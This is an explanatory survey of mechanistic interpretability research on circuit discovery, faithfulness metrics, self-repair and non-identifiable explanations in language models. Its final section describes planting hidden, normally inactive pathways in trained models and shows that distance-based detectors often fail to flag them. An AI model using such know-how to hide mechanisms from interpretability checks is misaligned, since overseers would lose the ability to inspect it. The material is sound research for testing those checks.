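Suppose parts A and B both feed into a third part. Its output depends on whether each of them has its clean or its corrupted value, and on how it combines them:

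| A | B | A OR B | A AND B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| corrupted | clean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| clean | corrupted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts with both parts intact (the top row) and corrupts one, while denoising starts with both corrupted (the bottom row) and restores one. If the parts combine through OR, only denoising changes the output. If they combine through AND, only noising does. If they are summed, either experiment reveals both parts.

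The size of one effect is also a poor guide to the size of the other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that neither limits the other without further assumptions. A researcher who suspects that two parts form an OR can restore each part separately in a corrupted run, or corrupt both together in a clean run. The first test is easier because it doesn't require knowing which parts belong together.

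In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the three patterns OR, AND and ADDER gates. They show that the usual search methods, which rely on noising, lose OR edges in different ways. A greedy search such as ACDC removes edges one at a time. Removing the edge from A changes nothing, so the search discards it permanently. The edge from B now matters because A is gone, so the search keeps it. If the search had started with B, it would have kept A instead. Edge attribution patching (EAP), a faster method, estimates each edge's effect while all the others are intact, so it drops both. EdgePruning trains a mask over all edges at once and keeps only one, since a second edge would make the circuit larger without improving its score.

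Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer toy transformer with two heads that each output 1, or 0 when ablated. If $x$ is the sum of their outputs, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ acts as an AND gate and $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ as an OR gate.

The smallest circuit with perfect faithfulness therefore contains all the AND and ADDER edges but only one edge from each OR gate, so a researcher who searches for it is looking for an incomplete circuit.

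To find the missing edges, Chen and colleagues run both the noising and denoising experiments on every edge and combine the two effects. In ACDC, for example, an edge stays in the circuit if the sum of the two effects exceeds a threshold. They also compare the experiments to classify the edges. Edges found only by noising count as AND edges, those found only by denoising count as OR edges, and the rest count as ADDER edges.

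They tested the procedure in GPT-2 small on three tasks, including the store sentences. They measured completeness by removing the circuit from the model and checking how much worse the model did, a simpler criterion than the one Wang and colleagues used. Removing the combined circuits hurt the model's performance more than removing noising circuits of the same size, and the gap was largest for EAP, which misses OR gates entirely.

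The combined circuits also varied less from run to run. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair differed. For 1,000-edge circuits on the store sentences, the combined procedure lowered the average count by about 90 for EdgePruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. They report only these reductions, so it is hard to say what share of the differences the procedure removed.

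Faithfulness was about the same as with noising alone, and they concede that this makes it hard to show an advantage over existing methods. Their theory predicts this result, because a second OR edge adds nothing to faithfulness.

The gate labels are less certain than the circuits. If noising yields more edges than denoising, some ordinary ADDER edges will look like AND edges, and the reverse imbalance creates false OR edges. Chen and colleagues give both circuits the same number of edges, which reduces the problem but can't rule it out. Still, the OR gates they found in GPT-2 small make sense, because nearly all of them combine heads with the same role, such as several heads that help detect the repeated name.

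### Parts that take over

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* distinguishes two kinds of redundancy, overdetermination and preemption. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. This corresponds to an OR gate. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's does nothing, but his would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown hers.

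Preemption is easier to detect because a researcher can ablate the known part and retest the others. With overdetermination, there is no known part to start from. According to the paper, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model as of 2024. Causes in a neural network usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. The OR edges that Chen and colleagues found are candidates, but an edge qualified if its individual effect fell below a cutoff, even if the effect wasn't zero.

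Wang and colleagues had already found a well-known example of preemption in the store-sentence circuit, where backup heads take over when a researcher ablates the heads that copy the name. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They then compared the layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the answer's logit, with its total effect, which is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated.

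On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers may depend on the missing output. After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout.

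Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text from the models' training data. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

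Some of this repair doesn't involve any other part taking over. Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation step divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything else. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation, $S'$ the divisor after it and $d$ the head's direct effect, then removing the head changes the logit by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} \;-\; \frac{S}{S'}\, d ,$$

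provided no other part reacts. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in the divisor has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. They also found individual MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's contribution and cancel less of it when the head is gone.

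Ablation can therefore create the same problem as amplification, because the model's reaction may result from an unnatural state. In one head of Pythia-160M, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit that the head supported. The head was in the last attention layer and no MLP came after it, so only normalisation could have caused the rise. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was learned, but they now consider it possible that many cases are just side effects of pushing the model off its natural distribution.

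A small ablation effect can therefore mean that the model doesn't use the part, that another part has replaced it, or that normalisation has masked its loss. Comparing the direct effect with the total effect reveals the repair. To find its source, a researcher can repeat the ablation with the normalisation factor frozen, then with later heads or MLPs frozen as well. Rushing and Nanda are fairly unconcerned about the consequences for circuit discovery, because a few parts usually matter far more than the rest and partial repair rarely hides them. However, it could easily push a borderline part below the threshold for inclusion.

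### Interactions grow with distance

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how much noising and denoising disagree. Let $Y$ be the output, with one subscript for the state of the tested part and a second for the rest of the model, each clean ($c$) or corrupted ($x$). The interaction is

$$\mathrm{INT} = \underbrace{(Y_{cc} - Y_{xc})}_{\text{noising effect}} - \underbrace{(Y_{cx} - Y_{xx})}_{\text{denoising effect}} .$$

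The values in the table above give −1 for OR, +1 for AND and 0 for a sum. Real models produce values in between, and the sign shows which of the two experiments is more likely to miss the part.

They prove an upper bound on the interaction:

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,K .$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change that corruption makes to the part's output, $\delta_B$ is the change it makes to everything that bypasses the part, and $K$ is the greatest curvature of the later computation between these states. If the later computation were linear, $K$ would be zero. For six heads in the store-sentence circuit, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the clean and the patched activation. With a bigger change, the measured effect therefore depends less on the part alone and more on how it combines with the rest of the model.

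The choice of prompts determines this distance. On subject-verb agreement, where only one word changes from singular to plural, noising and denoising gave almost identical rankings of the heads in GPT-2 small, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the store sentences, the correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was only 0.15 when the corrupted prompt used unrelated names.

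Noising and denoising disagree about heads that clearly matter. In GPT-2 small, one of the heads that copy the right name had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads (2.58) but only the twelfth-largest noising effect (0.29). Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising. Denoising missed other heads. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name were all in the top 26 under noising, but eight of them fell out of the top 26 under denoising.

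These measurements also show that only four of the eight backup heads Wang and colleagues identified behave much like the main name-copying heads. Three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were ablated, so they don't seem to take over from them. Other heads do take over. One head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and another switched from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and measured direct effects, so their results aren't strictly comparable with these.

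Scores for individual heads also don't predict the effect of ablating a group of them. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact, so the published circuit leaves out heads that help. When the circuit is ablated, the 118 heads lower the logit difference by 1.08, pushing the model towards the wrong name.

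Making the prompts more similar is one remedy, but it can also hide parts. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, four heads that help detect the repeated name did not rank in the top 26 under noising. One of them had ranked second when the corrupted prompt used unrelated names. Swapping the names leaves a repeated name in both prompts, so patching can't detect parts that depend on the repetition.

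Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead recommend treating the interaction as information. Calculating it requires clean, corrupted, noised and denoised runs. A large value means that the part's importance depends on the state of other parts. Identifying those parts requires joint ablations, and even testing only pairs means 10,296 combinations for 144 heads. Some popular benchmarks barely test for this problem. In 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, the interaction was practically zero for every part, so a search method could do well on them and still miss interacting parts in a trained model.

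### Verified links that do not form a path

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* also warns against joining causal links that researchers have tested separately. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the survival, since the hiker would have lived without it.

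The same thing can happen in a network with thresholds. Suppose A raises B from 3 to 4, and the model gives its answer whenever B is above 2. Ablating A lowers B to 3, and ablating B changes the answer, so both links pass their tests. But B is still above 2 when A is ablated, so the answer stays the same. A diagram with arrows from A to B and from B to the answer would wrongly suggest that the answer depends on A.

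The links from A to B and from B to the output chain reliably if A can set B to any value B can take and B lies on every route from A to the output. According to the paper, this is unlikely for single neurons, heads or features because so many routes run in parallel. The whole residual stream vector can lie on every route, but it is too coarse to interpret. A researcher can expose a false path by ablating A and measuring the output directly, then using path patching to check whether any effect passes through B.

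Requiring every node to affect the output helps guard against false paths, but it may also remove the early steps of a mechanism. For example, a feature circuit for Pythia-70M, a small language model that predicts "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3, contained a layer 3 feature for continuing sequences, but nothing led into it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The search found features for particular numbers in the first layer, then features for lists of numbers, then features for increasing sequences. This method exposes the missing steps, but including every local dependency would quickly make the graph unreadable.

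### Features that matter because they are off

Attribution graphs leave out inactive features, and ablation can't find them either, because it sets activations to zero and theirs are already zero. But the behaviour may depend on such a feature staying off. Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar people suppress them. When the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the "can't answer" features are off, and a graph of the active features can show how the model gets from the name to "basketball". But the graph leaves out the suppression, without which Haiku might have declined to answer.

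A contrasting prompt can reveal this. If the question is about an invented person, the "can't answer" features are active, and a researcher can copy their values into the Michael Jordan prompt. If Haiku then declines to answer, the features' inactivity on the original prompt was part of the mechanism. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* similarly recommends looking for redundant causes by ablating active parts and also injecting high activations into inactive ones. Taking the injected value from a real prompt at least keeps the feature within its natural range, though the combination with a famous name may still be unnatural.

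### One score for every position

A head can do different things at different tokens, but many automatic search methods give each head or edge a single score for the whole prompt. Suppose an edge adds 1 to the logit difference at one token and subtracts 1 at another. Its total is zero, so the search drops it even though it matters at both tokens.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) extends edge attribution patching to score edges separately at each position. This is harder when prompts differ in length, because the fifth token of one may play a different role from the fifth token of another. The paper therefore uses a dataset schema, which marks stretches of text that play the same role in every prompt. In the store sentences, these could be the first name, the second name and the name of the giver.

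The circuits from this search balanced size and faithfulness better than those from earlier methods. But the search may not have recovered missing parts, since a circuit can also shrink by dropping an edge at the positions where it does nothing. To check whether an edge's effects cancel across positions, a researcher can patch the edge at one stretch of text at a time and compare the results with patching it everywhere. Large effects with opposite signs and a total near zero would show that a single score across all positions had hidden the edge.

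## Can a circuit score well and still be the wrong one?

Wang and colleagues reported that their store-sentence circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) scored the same circuit with small changes to the procedure and got results above 100% and below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit gives the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model does, and a score below 0% means it ranks the wrong name higher. Even with one agreed procedure, many different circuits could get a perfect score.

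### Sensitivity to the ablation method

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole heads outside the circuit with averages. Miller and colleagues instead replaced the signals on individual connections, which raised the score substantially. When they also took the circuit's token positions into account, the median score rose well above 100%. This result is awkward because this version best matches the original hypothesis. Using replacement values from single prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position.

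A circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing by the full model's result. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. If we average first and then divide, the circuit scores 2.5/2.5, or 100%. If we compute a percentage for each prompt and then average, it scores (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher scores on their circuit. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average even if its logit difference is far too high on some prompts and far too low on others.

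Even when a model is compiled from a known program, its correct circuit can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled this way rather than trained. It outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries each token's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct and faulted three search methods, all based on resampling, for not fully recovering it. When all three methods worked on connections and were compared with the resampling circuit instead, each recovered it perfectly.

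Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit can be optimal only for a given set of prompts and ablation method. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation suits one who cares only about which name it picks. Researchers who use different ablation methods are therefore asking different questions, which explains some of the variation but not why a good circuit should fail on so many individual prompts.

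### Ranking circuits of the same size

Unstable scores would matter less if better circuits still scored higher than worse ones. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on circuits of equal size. It started from four reference circuits from published analyses of language models and ten from InterpBench, a benchmark of small models with known circuits.

| Task | Reference circuit | Held-out performance |
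|---|---|---|
| Store sentences | 963 connections | 99.00% |
| Greater-Than (complete a later year) | 235 connections | 99.67% |
| Docstring (complete Python documentation) | 24 connections | 34.00% |
| Acronym | 8 heads | 87.67% |
| Ten InterpBench tasks | 72–587 connections | 97.33–100% |

Held-out performance is the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the full model's answer or, for Greater-Than, a valid year. Geng and colleagues measured it by always replacing the signals outside the circuit with values from other prompts. They computed faithfulness on a separate set of prompts, using the KL divergence (how far apart two distributions are) between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's. For faithfulness, they tried replacing the outside signals with values from other prompts, with averages and with zeros. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with better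 held-out performance gets the lower faithfulness score.

They first made candidates by swapping parts of each reference circuit for parts outside it. When activations were replaced with values from other prompts, the score misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of candidate pairs on each of the four language-model tasks. Using zeros instead raised the rate on Greater-Than from 4.4% to 53.4%, slightly worse than chance.

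They then compared circuits found by search methods, including ACDC and edge attribution patching (EAP) from the previous section. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which averages EAP's gradients over several points between the clean and corrupted states. Edge-SP trains a mask over the connections. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks and, in brackets, the average held-out performance lost in those pairs, in percentage points.

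| Search method | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The largest loss, 11.75 points, covers only pairs in which Edge-SP produced both circuits, on the four language-model tasks, with zeros as replacement values. Of those pairs, it includes only the 42.9% that the KL score misranked, so it is not the average loss from choosing circuits by faithfulness. The acronym task may account for much of the loss, because Edge-SP's circuits averaged only 33% there, against 88% for the reference circuit.

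Many of the other misrankings are close to ties. Among the edited circuits, when the replacement values came from other prompts, the median loss on the language-model tasks was 1 point. Each circuit ran on 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 1 point is three answers out of 300. Still, 333 of these 2,879 misrankings had a loss of at least 5 points.

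The score still misranked 18.0% of the pairs that the search methods produced when it used values from other prompts instead of zeros. Held-out performance is also measured by an intervention with values from other prompts, so this result avoids an objection that a supporter of zero ablation could raise to the results with zeros, that the two measures test different things. Scores based on the logit difference and on probabilities did about as badly, at 16.4% and 17.6%.

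Geng and colleagues suspect the cause is that a circuit has to run on replaced inputs, and one circuit may happen to work better with these than another. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the full model's own signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. The better circuit then scored higher in 96 pairs, on held-out prompts as well. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

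This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to misranking, but the search could try up to 50 restorations per pair. The result would be more convincing if the same search rarely reversed pairs that the score had ranked correctly. The restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute by itself, so Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a better score. They also point out that a circuit can reproduce all the model's answers without containing the mechanism the model used to produce them.

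### Tens of thousands of explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations can pass the usual tests perfectly. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it describes a model whose parameters can be determined uniquely from the data. They called a circuit explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria.

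Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could test every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and they found 85 that got every answer right. For each one, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, dividing each neuron's activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

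A small made-up network shows how two interpretations can fit the same neurons. It has two hidden values, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and returns "true" if $h_1 - h_2$ exceeds 0.2.

| Inputs equal to 1 | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | false |
| one | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | true |
| both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | false |

If we count $h_1$ as 1 when it is above 0.3, it computes OR. If we count $h_2$ as 1 when it is above 0.5, it computes AND. The output is then "OR but not AND", which is XOR. But we could also set the threshold at 0.7 for $h_1$ and 0.1 for $h_2$. Then $h_1$ computes AND, $h_2$ computes OR, and the output is again correct for every input.

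An interchange intervention can separate these two readings. Suppose we run the network on the input (1, 1) but replace $h_1$ with its value on (0, 1), which is 0.5. If $h_1$ represents OR, the output should stay "false", because OR is 1 on both inputs. If $h_1$ represents AND, the output should become "true", because AND is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. The network computes 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 and returns "false", which rules out the AND reading.

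However, such swaps don't always leave a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to search their XOR network for places that could hold the algorithms' variables. They found 159 placements with 100% interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one interpretation. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation either.

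The implications for large models are less clear, since nobody can enumerate the candidate explanations. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose to four. Language models use the same parts for a huge number of tasks, which may also limit the alternatives.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and examined only its last few layers, which were small enough to search. Those layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) cites recent work arguing that several structurally distinct circuits can faithfully support one task in a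 large language model. The search used in that work penalised overlap between the circuits.

None of this shows how many circuits fit a given behaviour of a large model. But a perfect score can't establish that there is only one, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models to show why.

### Two subcircuits that behave alike

The 85 circuits only had to compute XOR correctly, so a stricter comparison might eliminate most of them. In a follow-up experiment, other researchers tried a stricter comparison on a similar XOR network and again found many perfect subcircuits. Many of these were not contained in one another, so they were not just one circuit with useless parts added. Two of the best, numbered 34 and 44, also behaved alike when the researchers added noise to the inputs or scaled them far beyond the training range, for example from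 (0, 1) to (0, 10).

The researchers then changed activations inside the network, both at nodes in the subcircuit and at nodes outside it.

| Nodes changed | Values in the normal range | Values far outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | 34 followed the full network slightly better than 44 | Most subcircuits passed |
| Outside the subcircuit | Little effect, so both passed | Both failed |

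The gentler intervention was more informative here than extreme values inside the subcircuit, which probably revealed little because the network's tanh units saturate. Tanh always lies between −1 and 1. It is 0.995 for an input of 3 and 0.99999 for an input of 6, so a very strong intervention drives the full network and any subcircuit to nearly the same state.

The failure in the last cell is harder to interpret. It shows that the excluded nodes can affect the output when a researcher makes their activations strong enough, but not that they do so on natural inputs. This matters for predicting what happens when another part of the network malfunctions, but it does little to undermine a claim about normal operation.

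Subcircuit 34 did better on average across all four tests, though the researchers considered the gap too small to be conclusive. The ranking may also depend on how the network was trained. In a second network, trained without noise, one subcircuit withstood noise better and another extrapolated better to scaled inputs.

### How much circuits change with the data

In a large model, researchers see only the circuit that their search returns. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), who also worked on the XOR study, examined how much this circuit changes when the search is repeated. They ran EAP and its variants on the store sentences, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

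They varied the data in three ways. They bootstrapped it by drawing 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts occurred several times and others not at all. They also generated fresh datasets of the same kind and paraphrased the prompts. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The third column below converts the index to a number of edges for two circuits of 100 edges each.

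| What changed | Jaccard index | Shared edges out of 100 | Answers differing from the full model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 72 | 44% |
| Fresh datasets | 0.790 | 88 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 89 | 15% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable because the researchers didn't paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. But a circuit is not a stable finding if it loses over a quarter of its edges when some of the same prompts are drawn twice.

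Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on the store sentences. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation also adds noise.

The search settings mattered even more. On Greater-Than, two variants of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet they did about equally well, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. Intervention strength also had an effect. When the researchers corrupted GPT-2 small's prompts with random noise, the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2.

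Most of this is evidence against the search methods, not evidence that many good circuits exist. A circuit that gives a different answer from the model on 44% of prompts doesn't score well. The two Greater-Than circuits are closer to the problem in this section's title, because they have similar scores but share hardly any edges. Méloux and colleagues also count all edges equally, and they acknowledge that circuits may share a stable core and differ only in less important edges.

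How similar two circuits look also depends on what we compare. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step in simple logical proofs, with either all weights available or 75% of them fixed at zero. The overlap between the models was high for their ten highest-scoring attention heads but low, and sometimes close to chance, for groups of connections.

The high overlap between the two models' top heads depended largely on how the researchers broke ties. Suppose we list the top ten heads in each model, but only three are clearly important and the next 20 have equal scores. If the same 20 heads are tied in both models and we fill the other seven places in numerical order, the lists share seven heads even if the important ones are all different. If we fill those places at random, we expect only two or three of the seven to match. Sheng and Fu found a similarly sharp drop when they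 chose among tied heads at random. Their result shows that an apparent shared circuit can be an artefact of a sorting rule, but because they compared two trained models, it doesn't show that either has several valid circuits.

### The dead salmon

Some explanations pass tests even when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time reported regions of the salmon's brain that predicted social emotions. Such an analysis tests thousands of small regions at once, and some will pass by chance unless it corrects for the number of tests.

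The equivalent in interpretability is a network with random weights, which contains no learned mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of random networks. We have already seen two examples: the direction that DAS found inside a random MLP, and the perfect alignments between random Pythia models and an algorithm for the store sentences.

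To use this as a control, a researcher repeats the entire procedure on a randomised copy of the model, including the search for a circuit and the choice of settings. If the random copy does equally well, the original result is not evidence of a learned mechanism. A random model has almost no preference between "Mary" and "John", so a score expressed as a percentage of its logit difference is meaningless. A better score measures how closely the circuit's outputs match the random model's.

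Passing this control shows only that the method would not find such a circuit in just any network. The trained model could still contain several other circuits that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore also asks researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to report how uncertain it is. A later section covers formal tests of this kind.

### Can several circuits all be right?

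Perhaps we shouldn't expect a single explanation. Philosophers of science who defend explanatory pluralism argue that several explanations of the same thing can all be true, because they serve different purposes or simplify at different levels. For example, one researcher may say that a group of heads detects the repeated name, and another may list the features inside those heads. These explanations list different parts but don't conflict.

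This reply works if one description summarises the other and both predict the same result for any intervention they both cover. It can also explain why fine details vary while broader findings stay the same. Sheng and Fu cite research in which algorithms and types of component persisted across training and model size, even though the particular heads changed.

When a model really has two mechanisms for the same job, as with an OR gate, the circuit for each is a correct but incomplete description. The full explanation includes both.

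The pluralist reply fails when two explanations disagree at the same level. In the made-up XOR network, $h_1$ can't mean both OR and AND, because the two readings predict different outputs for the same swap. Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed in their XOR study so that pluralism could not easily reconcile the explanations they counted.

The 159 placements that passed every swap are a less clear case. Each is correct about the swaps it describes, and two of them conflict only if we also claim that the variable is in only one place. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions.

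A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation only has to be useful for predicting or controlling the model. Wu and colleagues used this argument to defend DAS against the charge of illusion. Whether that is enough depends on what the explanation is used for. Suppose an engineer wants to remove a dangerous behaviour and deletes a circuit with a faithfulness of 100%. If a second circuit can produce the same behaviour, the behaviour will continue. The engineer needed to know whether the deleted circuit was the only one that could produce it, which faithfulness does not measure.

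## Can a test tell when an intervention worked by the wrong route?

Faithfulness and interchange accuracy measure what a model outputs, but an intervention can produce the right output by the wrong route. Grant and colleagues proposed a test for harmless departures from natural activity, but conceded they had no principled way to identify the harmful ones for every kind of claim. Such tests are hard to check because nobody knows all the routes inside a trained language model. Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in trained models, so they know where each pathway is and can switch it off.

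### Planting the pathways

The experiments used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The answer depends on the subject's gender in one task and on whether the subject is singular or plural in the other, subject-verb agreement. An intervention succeeds if it makes the model give the other answer.

Each intervention changes the activation at one layer and token position, called the site. The planted pathway acts through 24 units in an MLP two or four layers after the site. It is inactive on every benchmark prompt and activates only when an intervention pushes the site's activation past its natural range. Each standard deviation beyond that range changes the logit difference by 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20. Liu and Chen checked in every configuration that planting the pathway left all the model's ordinary decisions unchanged.

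There are four families of pathway:

- Silent pathways activate units that are never active on the benchmark prompts.
- Hijack pathways take over neurons that are active on ordinary prompts and drive them outside their usual range.
- Distributed pathways also push active neurons out of range, but spread the effect over many of them.
- In-range pathways keep every unit within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

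The first three are unit-visible, meaning that a researcher who looked at the right unit would find an unusual value.

An intervention's label comes from comparing its result with the pathway on and off. If the new answer leads by 4 logits with the pathway on and by 1 with it off, the pathway supplied 3 of the 4 logits, or 75% of the margin. An intervention counts as pathway-dominated if the pathway supplies more than half. The experiments cover about 1.4 million interventions, over 900,000 of them in models with a planted pathway. Most of the rest were in unmodified models, where no such label exists.

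A detector scores each intervention without access to its label, and a good detector gives higher scores to interventions that worked by the wrong route. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-route intervention scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. For example, if two wrong-route interventions score 5 and 2, and two genuine ones score 3 and 1, the wrong-route intervention scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank the pairs backwards.

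### Distance from natural activity

An obvious approach is to measure how unusual the altered activation is. One detector takes its distance to the nearest natural activations. Another, local PCA distance, allows for the fact that natural activations vary more in some directions than in others. Grant and colleagues compute it by taking a natural activation $x_i$ and its nearest neighbours, and finding the few directions that account for at least 95% of the variation among them. If $P_i$ projects onto those directions, the distance of an altered activation $v$ is

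$$D(v) = \min_i \big\| (I - P_i)(v - x_i) \big\| .$$

Movement along the usual directions costs nothing, and only the remainder counts.

Among successful interventions, neither distance had an AUROC above 0.62 for any model, task or pathway family. On the gender task, both AUROCs were between 0.21 and 0.46, so the interventions that worked by the wrong route tended to be closer to natural activity than the genuine ones.

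Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking shift in activation can change the model's decision through a hidden pathway, while success through the model's own mechanism often needs a larger shift. Suppose an intervention has to change the logit difference by 6, and the model's own mechanism contributes 1 for each standard deviation the activation moves. Without the hidden pathway, the activation must move 6 standard deviations. If the pathway adds another 3 per standard deviation, the total is 4, and a move of 1.5 standard deviations is enough.

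If this is the reason, the result depends partly on how strong the planted pathways are. A weaker pathway would need a larger intervention, which distance at the site might then reveal. The benchmark uses a fixed strength, so it doesn't show how weak a pathway would have to be for that to happen.

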